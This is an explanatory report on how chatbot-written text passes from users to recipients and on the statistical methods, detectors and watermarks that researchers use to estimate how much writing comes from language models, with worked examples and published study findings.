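# How chatbot text spreads beyond the person who asked, and how it is traced

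## From a chatbot's answer to people who never asked

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a statistical system trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing is likely to continue. People use chatbots to write emails, job applications, reports and computer code, and they pass some of the output on to others. A tenant who opens a letter or a clerk who reads an application may have to deal with a chatbot's text without ever having used a chatbot.

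In this report, the output is the text that a model returns, and the user is the person who asked for it. An intermediary is any person, institution or program that passes the text on, with or without changes. The user is often the first intermediary. A recipient is anyone who reads the text or is affected by it without having asked for it. AI text is text that a language model generated or substantially edited, though some studies count only one of these.

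### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Rent" would usually be one token, while a rarer word such as "subletting" may take two or three. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds more than 100,000. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. Because of the random draw, the same request made twice usually produces two different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness, or remove it by having the program always take the most probable token, but chatbots normally run with some randomness.

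Entropy measures how open the next step is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. In an invented example, a model writing a letter has reached "I am writing to" and assigns 40% to "inform", 30% to "let", 20% to "notify" and 10% to "confirm". The entropy is 1.85 bits, close to the 2 bits of an even choice among four. Later, after "twelve months, or one full", the model assigns 97% to "year" and 1% to each of three alternatives, and the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Free prose has many points like the first, while computer code, legal formulas and statements of fact have more like the second.

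These probabilities also help determine when shared wording is evidence of copying. The chance that two independent drafts pick the same token at a given point is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.30 at the first point and 0.94 at the second. Over ten points like the first, the chance of complete agreement falls to about six in a million. Over ten like the second, it is still better than even. So if two letters share a long stretch of free prose, they very probably come from one original, but two programs that share a few lines may simply solve the same problem. Stock phrases in prose are an exception, since a polite opening can be almost as predictable as a line of code.

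Some patterns also recur across a model's outputs. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, explain that training data can contain too much of some kinds of writing, which leads models to use certain words, phrases and punctuation marks more than people do. For example, em dashes are common in journalism and academic prose, and models use even more of them. People type em dashes too, so a single one doesn't show that a model wrote a page, but the excess becomes visible in a very large collection of pages.

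### From the user to the recipient

In an invented case, a landlord with four apartments wants to raise a tenant's rent from $1,400 to $1,500 from March 1 and asks a chatbot for a firm but polite letter. One sentence in the four-paragraph letter gives the tenant thirty days to object, but the law in that city allows sixty. The landlord never mentioned a deadline. The model added one because letters of this kind commonly include one.

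The landlord cuts a paragraph, adds a line about the broken gate and emails the letter. This makes the landlord an intermediary as well as a user, and the email is the carrier. In other cases the carrier might be a forum post, a printed report or a file of code. The tenant is the recipient. She sees her landlord's name at the bottom and has no particular reason to think a language model was involved, or to wonder who came up with the thirty days.

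The landlord saves the letter as a template and uses it the next year for the other three apartments. A relative who manages a building of forty units borrows the file and puts her own letterhead on it. This intermediary never used the chatbot and may not know that it wrote the original. One of her tenants posts a photograph of the letter in a neighborhood group, where somebody summarizes it as "you get thirty days to object." A reader repeats that to a friend over the phone. One request has now reached dozens of households, and the wrong deadline has reached more people than any sentence in the letter. If the group is public, a later language model may be trained on its posts.

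Someone could have caught the mistake each time the text was passed on. The landlord was best placed to catch it, having seen both the request and the answer, but had little to lose from a short deadline. The people with a strong interest in the right number saw the text later and knew less. Without a chatbot, the landlord might have copied an old letter from the internet with the same thirty days in it, so the error alone doesn't show how much difference the chatbot made.

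### Exact wording, edited wording and ideas

At different points in this chain, the output spread word for word, in edited form, and as a claim that people restated in their own words.

Exact wording is the easiest thing to trace because anyone with two copies can compare them. Free prose has high entropy, so a long match is good evidence of a common source. But most letters and emails are private, so nobody can search them, and a match between two letters doesn't show that their common source was a chatbot.

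When a person edits chatbot text, long matches with the original break into short ones, which can also occur by chance. Each rewritten sentence also makes the model's habitual words a smaller share of the text. Often, though, a person writes the draft and the model revises it. The result mixes the two sources sentence by sentence, so the question "did a chatbot write this?" has no yes or no answer.

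When a chatbot revises a text, it can change more than the style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each with a first draft, an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to three language models and asked for several kinds of revision, from general improvement to correcting only the grammar. They then converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The models' revisions shifted the embeddings further than the students' did, and mostly in the same direction rather than in various directions, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

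Distance between embeddings also reflects some differences in style, so it doesn't show how often a reader would have understood a different claim. In one example, though, the edit did change the claim. A student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After a grammar edit, the reason read "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite and no longer supports the conclusion. A user who skims such an edit and sends it off spreads a claim they never made.

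Restated ideas are the hardest to trace, because none of the chatbot's wording remains to compare. The friend on the phone repeats the thirty-day figure in their own words, and the figure could also have come from an old lease or another state's law. An unusual mistake, such as a reference to a court case that never took place, can sometimes help trace a claim to a chatbot. Otherwise the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give a chatbot to some people but not others, then compare what the two groups say.

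Chatbots may often influence writing this way, without supplying the wording. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot however they liked. The researchers classified 28 of the 55 as having generated less than 40% of their text with it, based on the participants' own reports and the conversation records. In a small pilot, some participants had used the chatbot only to look things up or to get criticism of their work. A search of those essays for a model's wording could find very little, however much the model had contributed to the argument.

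### How much chatbot use is writing

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots and 24% did so daily. Overall use was 33% in 2024, although the question has changed somewhat since. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work. The published list of purposes ranges from searching for information to companionship but doesn't include writing, so figures on writing have to come from other sources.

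In a poll of American adults reported in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 32% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for help with writing, and 58% had used it to look something up. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, up to July 2025, by topic. The three most common topics were writing, practical guidance and seeking information, which together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Writing was the most common work-related use. It accounted for 40% of work messages in June 2025, according to a passage of the study that National Review reproduced.

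According to the same passage, about two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user had supplied, and the rest asked for something new. David Deming, a co-author of the paper, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) examples such as summarizing documents, critiquing op-eds and "cutting 1,000 words down to 800". The student with a draft is therefore more typical than the landlord who orders a whole letter. This matters for tracing because a method that recognizes only text written by a model from start to finish will miss much of what people do with ChatGPT.

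Writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages over the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, but the number of writing requests almost certainly rose. A 50% increase in total messages would offset that drop, and Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled between January and August 2025, while messages had been growing faster than users. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the daily total in its title. A share of 24% makes about 600 million writing messages a day, of which some 200 million would ask for new text. Nobody has measured how many texts reach a recipient, but the number must be much smaller, because several messages often go into one letter and many letters never leave the user's computer.

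According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people used ChatGPT by August 2026, and writing was still among the leading uses. By December the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) pointed out that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, writing is more common in work messages than in others. These data exclude accounts that organizations manage for their staff, so they probably miss much office correspondence.

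Some people also get model text through a search engine, which they wouldn't think of as an intermediary. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot, even if every chatbot user reads them too.

### What the provider sees and what the recipient sees

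The company that runs a chatbot has the request and the output on its servers. OpenAI (2026) reports that, for its public statistics, it uses automated classifiers to sort messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, wants a task done or is merely expressing something. It publishes only totals for large groups. In such statistics, a rent letter and a private diary entry can both count as writing. The company does not see what the user does with the answer. A landlord who asked for the rent letter may send it unchanged, rewrite it or throw it away. If the chatbot is built into an email program, one company may handle both the draft and the sending, but it loses track of the text once somebody copies it into another program.

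The recipient sees the text but not the conversation that produced it. A tenant can study every word of a landlord's letter and still not know whether a chatbot wrote all of it or only checked the commas. Even an employer whose name is on a letter may not know. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of recent AI users had used it to help with their work, but only about 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot. Much of this use apparently happens on workers' own initiative, with free or personal accounts. The user could connect the text to the conversation, and surveys depend on users to do so, but people forget, and some have reasons to keep quiet. Once the letter has become a template, the person who sends it may not know whether a chatbot helped write it.

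Outside researchers therefore mostly start from the recipient's end, with texts they can collect. Bestvater and colleagues found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026. Among the pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Their count includes pages that a model wrote or substantially edited. It doesn't show what anyone had asked for or how many people read the result, and it gives every page equal weight.

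Researchers have three main ways to trace AI text, all of which rely on wording and so can't trace ideas that have been restated in different words. Word statistics compare how often certain words occur in a large collection before and after chatbots arrived. They give an estimate of the share of AI text in the collection but don't identify individual documents. A detector is a program that judges from wording alone whether a single text is AI-written. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices, which the provider adds during generation by using a secret key to steer the random draw of tokens. Only someone with the key can read it. Watermarking works poorly where entropy is low, because when the next token is almost certain, the key can hardly change which one is drawn.

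## Estimating the share of AI text from word frequencies

Word statistics work on large collections because they combine many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of the sentences people write and 10% of those chatbots write, and a quarter of the sentences in a collection come from chatbots. A sentence with "crucial" then has a 62.5% chance of being a chatbot's. Someone who flagged every such sentence would be wrong about more than a third of them and would miss the 90% of chatbot sentences that don't contain the word.

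The total count is much more informative. "Crucial" should appear in 4% of the sentences, compared with 2% if people had written them all. In 10,000 sentences, that is about 400 occurrences instead of 200, and chance would seldom change the count by more than 40. A researcher can therefore estimate how many of the 10,000 sentences came from a chatbot without knowing which ones. In a letter of twenty sentences, the expected count is 0.8 instead of 0.4, which is too small a difference to detect.

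### The mixture method

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated a collection as a mixture of human and AI sentences. If a is the share of AI sentences, then for any word

observed frequency = (1 − a) × human frequency + a × AI frequency

For "crucial" this gives 4% = (1 − a) × 2% + a × 10%, so a is 2/8, or 25%.

One word gives a rough answer. Even with 10,000 sentences, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 20% to 30%. Liang and colleagues therefore used all the adjectives in the texts, apart from technical terms. Each adjective on its own would give a slightly different a, so they needed a way to combine them. For each sentence x they calculated P(x), the probability that a person's sentence would contain exactly those adjectives and no others, and Q(x), the same probability for a chatbot's sentence. They then chose the a that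 maximizes

Σ log[(1 − a) P(xᵢ) + a Q(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. This is a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the share under which the sentences they actually found would have been most probable. To get P and Q, they multiplied the probabilities of the separate words, as if each word occurred independently of the others. That isn't true of real writing, so the method needed testing on collections with a known answer.

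Researchers first applied the method to peer reviews, which are assessments of papers by other researchers. The human word frequencies came from reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, written before ChatGPT existed. The AI frequencies came from reviews that a language model wrote when given the papers and the conference's instructions to reviewers. The researchers then mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions from 0% to 25%, and the method's estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. The best detector they tried was off by up to 6.2 points on reviews similar to those it was trained on, compared with up to 1.8 points for the word-frequency method.

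In real ICLR reviews, the estimate rose from 1.6% of sentences before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 conference. It reached 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, while reviews for 15 Nature journals showed no significant change. Estimates were slightly higher for reviews submitted in the last three days before a deadline. For ICLR 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues report that a detector classed over 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated and a further 39% as edited or partly generated. Those percentages count whole reviews rather than sentences, so the rise since 2024 is hard to quantify.

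Liang and colleagues also tested which uses of a chatbot their method detects. The estimate barely changed when they had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in older reviews, but the method counted a review as AI text when a model had expanded it from a list of bullet points. The method therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely and had a chatbot write up the notes from one who had a chatbot write the review without reading the paper.

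*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, applied the method to 1.12 million scientific papers and preprints. The researchers had a model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from them, so that the human and AI samples had much the same content. They estimated that by September 2024 models had substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. The method also gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT, so a few percentage points of any estimate may be error. The researchers also inspected 200 computer science papers from February 2024 by hand and found that only two disclosed using a language model.

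### The excess-word method

The mixture method needs samples of AI text, so researchers have to guess which models people used and what they asked for. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) avoided this guess by adapting the idea of excess mortality. Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The study applied the same comparison to words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each word, it projected the 2021–2022 frequency trend to 2024 and compared the result with the word's actual frequency that year.

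Suppose the trend implies that 10% of abstracts should contain at least one word from a list of marker words, and 24% do. If nothing else made those words more common, language models account for the extra 14 points, so they affected at least 14% of abstracts. The real share is probably higher, because some abstracts are written or edited with a model without gaining a marker word, and others would have contained one anyway.

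In the real data, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in 2024. But "delves" is rare, and a more common word can give a higher estimate of the share of affected abstracts. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so on this word alone, at least 5.2% of abstracts were affected. The gaps for different words can't be added up, because one abstract may contain several of them. Kobak and colleagues instead counted abstracts with at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and reported that at least 13.5% of abstracts were affected.

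Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, such as the pandemic. In 2021, nearly all the words that jumped in frequency were about a subject, such as "lockdown" and "coronavirus". In 2024, nearly all were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives that fit any topic. A new research field would be unlikely to cause a jump in a word like "showcasing".

The lower bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Non-native English speakers may well use chatbots more. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may also be better at noticing and removing odd words in a chatbot's draft, so the true shares could be similar even though one lower bound is four times the other.

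### Complaints, press releases and job postings

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, used the mixture method on four kinds of text that people outside science read. The study appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in the journal *Patterns* that October. One kind was complaints about banks and other financial companies that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency.

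| Texts | Number | Latest data | Estimated AI share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 687,000 | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| Corporate press releases | 537,000 | September 2024 | 23.8% on Newswire, 16.5% on PRNewswire |
| LinkedIn job postings | 304 million | October 2023 | 3–4% overall, about 5–10% for firms with few vacancies |
| United Nations press releases | 16,000 | September 2024 | 13.7% |

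For texts from before ChatGPT, the method estimated an AI share of 1.5% for complaints and 2% to 3% for corporate press releases, which again indicates the size of the error. The estimates are shares of sentences, although Liang and colleagues also describe them as shares of complaints and press releases. If many people used a chatbot for only part of a complaint, the share of complaints containing some AI text would be higher than 17.7%.

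Young companies used the most AI text in their job postings. Among firms that posted no more than two vacancies a year, the estimated AI share was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. The AI share of complaints was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere. It was slightly higher in areas with fewer college graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). These figures compare places, so they don't show that the less educated people in a place were the ones using chatbots.

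Growth was fast until late 2023 and then slowed. Liang and colleagues suggest that the organizations comfortable with AI may already have adopted it, or that newer models produced text that was harder to distinguish from human writing. Word counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Open Forum's *Prompt for press release* that the figures were probably a lower bound, because the method has trouble with text that people have heavily edited. None of the data run past September 2024, and chatbot use has grown since then, so the share of AI text is probably higher now.

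### Why an estimate for biomedical papers reached 89%

*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined the full text of 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. It estimated that by December 2025, 89% of papers had involved a language model somewhere in the writing or editing. This is far above the 13.5% that another study estimated for 2024, although two of the three researchers worked on both studies.

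Part of the difference comes from a better use of the same counts. In the earlier example, where 10% of abstracts would have contained a marker anyway, a model could add a first marker only to the other 90%. If it did so in every abstract it processed, a rise of 14 points would require a share of 14/90, or 15.6%. In general,

a ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The correction is small here but large when the markers are common. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but the corrected bound is 17/67, or 25%.

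Holzwarth and colleagues then lengthened the list of markers so that nearly every text that had passed through a model would contain at least one, which should bring the lower bound close to the true share. They tried lists of different lengths, discarded those with a large statistical error, and kept the highest remaining bound. On simulated data where the true share was known, the result was always within 2 percentage points of it.

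The new method gives 31% for abstracts from 2024. Counting a paper if a chatbot was used in any of its main sections raises the 2024 figure to 52%, because a longer text offers more opportunities to use one. The rest of the rise, from 52% to 89%, comes from growth up to December 2025. The estimate for all of 2025 is 77%, compared with 57% in Kyle Siler's study of 7.3 million articles. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that Siler's estimate is also too low, because his method assumes that human and AI writing never use marker words at the same rate.

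The 89% is a share of papers, and much less than 89% of their text came from models. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues took random 255-word excerpts. In December 2025 they found signs of model use in 68% of excerpts from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and in 32% of excerpts from Methods sections, where they describe what they did. The figure for whole Methods sections was 54%, so authors often used a model for only part of the section.

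Turning the lower bound into an estimate also adds risk. If the expected frequency of a long list is 90% and the observed frequency is 98%, the formula gives 80%. If the expected frequency should have been 92%, the formula gives 75%, so an error of 2 points in the expectation changes the estimate by 5. The formula also assumes that authors who use a chatbot would otherwise have written marker words as often as everyone else. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained a word from one fixed list, compared with 79% of papers from other countries, where authors now use chatbots more. With that list, the 2025 estimates are 37% for the first group and 72% for the second. Weighted by each group's number of papers over the whole period, they average about 61%, while the calculation for all papers together gives 68%. A changing mix of countries may explain some of the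 difference, but the combined estimate looks a few points too high. The simulation couldn't have revealed this, because it used the same human vocabulary for chatbot users and non-users.

Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models for writing assistance. That is more consistent with a large majority of papers being written with language models than with 13.5%, even allowing for some growth since 2024.

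### When models and people change their words

All these methods depend on knowing how people would have written without chatbots. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, tested the excess-word method on years before ChatGPT, when the right answer was zero. Lee chose the marker words from half of the journals and measured them in the other half, and the results ranged from −0.8 to 2.9 points. For 2026, up to August, the same method gave 33.0%. Ordinary drift in the language is unlikely to explain a rise of that size, but a change in the journals' topics might explain some of it. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style, 14.7 of the 33 points remained.

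Changes in models' vocabulary are a harder problem. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) reviews research that traces many of the words models overuse to the training stage in which developers adjust a model to human preferences. Developers repeat this training for new models, and the overused words can change. Lee found that by 2026 other words had replaced the Korean marker words of 2024 and 2025, as new generations of models came out.

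In the mixture method, an outdated sample of AI text can badly distort the estimated share. Suppose human writers put "crucial" in 2% of their sentences and the models people now use put it in 6%, but the researcher's AI sample still has the old rate of 10%. If 4% of the observed sentences contain the word, the true AI share is 50%, but the researcher calculates 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues describe a real case in which the choice of AI sample affected the estimate. Two research groups applied mixture methods to computer science abstracts from early 2024 and estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%, after using different prompts and models to produce their AI samples.

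People also react to what they hear about chatbot style. "Delve" became less common after the press and researchers widely discussed it as a sign of ChatGPT, while less famous markers kept rising, according to work by Geng and Trotta that Lee cites. Deleting one famous word barely changes an estimate based on hundreds of words. But a writer who reworks the whole text may remove most of the markers, and then both methods will undercount AI text.

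The opposite error arises when people start using chatbots' favored words more often themselves. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found this happening in speech. If people now write "crucial" in 3% of their sentences instead of 2%, the estimated AI share in the first example falls from 25% to 14%. Kobak and colleagues expected this effect to be much smaller and slower than direct use of chatbots, but their method can't separate the two. The problem also grows every year as the last writing from before ChatGPT gets older.

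Lee found some evidence that whole abstracts changed at once. In 2026, an older, plainer verb meaning "to look at" appeared in 12.7% of Korean abstracts without any of the rising words, but in only 7.3% of those with at least one. If authors were picking up new words one at a time, there would be little reason for the old verb to be less common in the same abstracts. A model that rewrites the whole text would produce this pattern, but so would an author who had adopted the entire style.

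Even a perfect count wouldn't show how authors used the models. The mixture studies try to exclude light corrections, and in the study of scientific papers, proofreading by a model raised the estimate by only about 1 percentage point. Holzwarth and colleagues count any use that leaves a marker, so their 89% can include a paper in which a chatbot polished only one paragraph. To see which kind of use could explain the Korean figures, Lee had five models produce 1,437 abstracts under various instructions. Light editing introduced so few of the markers that it couldn't account for the 2026 vocabulary even if every author had used it. Having models draft whole abstracts could account for it if 77% to 97% of authors did so.

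## Detecting AI text page by page and correcting for errors

Unlike word statistics, a detector classifies each document separately. Researchers combine the results to estimate prevalence, the share of AI text in a collection, while a teacher or an editor may use a single result to accuse someone. An error rate that researchers can easily correct for may be far too high to justify an accusation.

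### Classifiers and tests of predictability

Some detectors are classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. Developers collect human-written texts, usually from before ChatGPT's release, and have language models write a counterpart to each, such as another review of the same restaurant. The pairs need to match in topic and type, because a detector trained mostly on human-written news and AI-written essays would learn to tell news from essays. During training, the detector scores each text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the detector's internal numbers to bring the score closer to the correct label. The developers then choose a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it.

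Pangram sells a classifier and offers a free one, Open Pangram, based on a small language model. Open Pangram's training examples include human texts that a model had edited, so a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI) can indicate a mixture. Bestvater and colleagues counted every web page that scored at least 0.2 as AI text. Classifiers depend heavily on their training examples. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a detector trained mostly on one type of text did well on that type and poorly on others.

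Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. The surprise of a token is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gave it. In the landlord's letter, "inform" had a probability of 40%, or a surprise of 1.3 bits, while a word with a probability of 1% would have 6.6 bits. Chatbots mostly choose likely tokens, so the average surprise of their text tends to be low. But a chatbot's poem about tax law will contain unlikely words, and a standard lease is predictable even if a lawyer wrote it.

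Binoculars, a free detector, therefore compares the actual surprise with the surprise one would expect at that point in the text. It uses two closely related language models, A and B:

score = (average surprise, under A, of the actual tokens) / (average surprise, under A, of the tokens that B predicts)

In an invented example, the models' predictions for a passage give an expected surprise of 3.0 bits per token. If the actual tokens average 2.5 bits, the score is 2.5/3.0, or 0.83, which is below a common threshold of 0.902 and points to a chatbot. If they average 3.0 bits, the score is 1.0, which points to a person.

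Because Binoculars needs no examples of AI text, it should in principle work on new models without retraining. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used it to look for websites that consist mostly of AI text. In 2025 the method worked well on test sites built with Wix, a commercial website builder, where the median page scored 0.86. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the median rose to 0.97 and the method recognized none of 67 new sites. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models from 2026.

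Pangram's paid detector recognized all the new Wix sites. It also classified 1,320 single pages without an error, half of them new Wix posts and half pages from 2014. Any threshold on the Binoculars score would have misclassified at least 37.5% of those pages. But checking 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars, which is why large studies often rely on free detectors.

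Formatting is another clue. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 97 features such as dashes, bold markers and blank lines. Given a random human text and a random AI text, it scored the AI text higher about 98% of the time, averaged over 17 models. It did especially well on recent models, for which tests based on how predictable the text is had become weaker. However, anyone can remove these traces by cleaning up the formatting, and some disappear when a user pastes the text into a plain email. The method may work better on a chatbot's raw output than on the text a recipient sees.

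### Accidental leftovers

Users sometimes paste more of a chatbot's reply than they meant to, such as an offer to shorten the text, a sentence beginning "As an AI language model", or a link with the tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. He and Govindan found a company site where every car-maintenance guide published after ChatGPT's release began with the marker that chatbots put before a block of web code.

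A leftover like this is close to proof, since a person would have almost no reason to type it. But an article about chatbots may quote the phrase, and a tagged link shows only that somebody copied the link from ChatGPT, perhaps into a text they wrote themselves. Leftovers are also rare, because many outputs contain none and most users would delete an obvious one. A search for them therefore gives a minimum number of AI texts, and finding none in a document is very weak evidence about who wrote it.

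### From flags to prevalence

A detector makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The mixture formula for word frequencies also works for flags, with the sensitivity in place of the AI frequency and the false-positive rate in place of the human frequency. Solved for prevalence, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

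prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a collection, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%. The prevalence of AI text is then (12 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 12.8%. In 10,000 texts, about 1,282 would be AI text. The detector would flag about 1,026 of those and about 174 of the human texts, for a total of 1,200.

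The two errors nearly cancel out here, but they often don't. If the sensitivity were 60%, the same 12% would imply a prevalence of 17.2%. With the original sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 4% instead of 2%, it would imply 10.5%. The correction depends on accurate error rates, which researchers have to measure on texts similar to the ones they are studying.

No such correction exists for a single text. The chance that a flag on one text is right depends on how common AI text is. If 1,000 of 10,000 texts are AI text, the same detector, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, flags 800 of them and 180 human texts, so about 82% of its flags are right. If only 100 are AI text, it flags 80 of them and 198 human texts, so only about 29% of its flags are right. Pangram made this argument in its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), against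 a competitor whose false-positive rate it had measured at 9.24%.

Detection is more accurate with more text from the same source. When He and Govindan judged each website by a single page, they missed about 15% of the AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human ones. With 15 pages per site, the rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%.

### How often detectors are wrong

The best commercial detectors now make few errors on long, clean English text. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. A sample of 200 can't rule out rare errors, though. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 200 right.

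Web pages are harder for detectors to classify. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard English test set. Among web pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that contained English and another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them. Pangram's newest paid version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same years. If a detector with that false-positive rate caught 80% of AI text, about 99% of its flags would be correct even if only 1% of texts were AI text.

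Detectors also differ in what they miss. In one English test set, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% of fully AI-written texts. On texts that people wrote with a model, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI texts, while Pangram 4 caught 71%. Text length also matters. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer.

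A free detector can do much worse if the user doesn't adjust the threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists false-positive rates for several detectors at a threshold of 0.5, which looks like a natural choice. One flagged 23% of human texts and another 96%, while Binoculars flagged almost none.

### Who gets wrongly accused

A school that wants to catch partial use of AI has to accept more false accusations against people who did their own writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both labeled very few of these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as well and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included. Chatbots often help produce mixed texts, since most writing requests to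 ChatGPT ask for changes to an existing text.

Tests of predictability also flag human writing that is predictable. The human-written sites that He and Govindan's method misclassified include one that hosts the Bible, which appears often in language models' training data. By the same logic, people who write in simple, conventional sentences, including many who learned English as a second language, should be more likely to have their writing mistaken for AI text.

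In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after the award. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no conclusive finding. To decide how much weight to give the flag, the prize would need the detector's false-positive rate on literary fiction of a similar style. An average rate over web pages or student essays is a poor substitute.

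Readers can't reliably recognize AI text unaided. He and Govindan ruled out manual verification because earlier research had found people poor at it, and Dolezal and colleagues cite three studies when they describe AI text as indistinguishable from human writing. Simple rules of thumb, such as looking for em dashes, don't help much either. In Bestvater and colleagues' samples, em dashes rose from about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to about 11 in 2026. Even if chatbots caused the entire increase, people would still have written about half of the dashes in the 2026 sample.

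### Five million web pages

The most thorough estimate of AI text on the web comes from Visokay and colleagues, who analyzed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains (registered site names). The pages come from 71 snapshots that the nonprofit Common Crawl took between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers counted a page as AI text if a model had written or edited it, and included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words.

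A simple random sample would contain few pages from the best-known sites, so the researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many other sites link to a domain and how important those sites are. They took every domain in the top tier and random samples from the other five, and later weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its true share.

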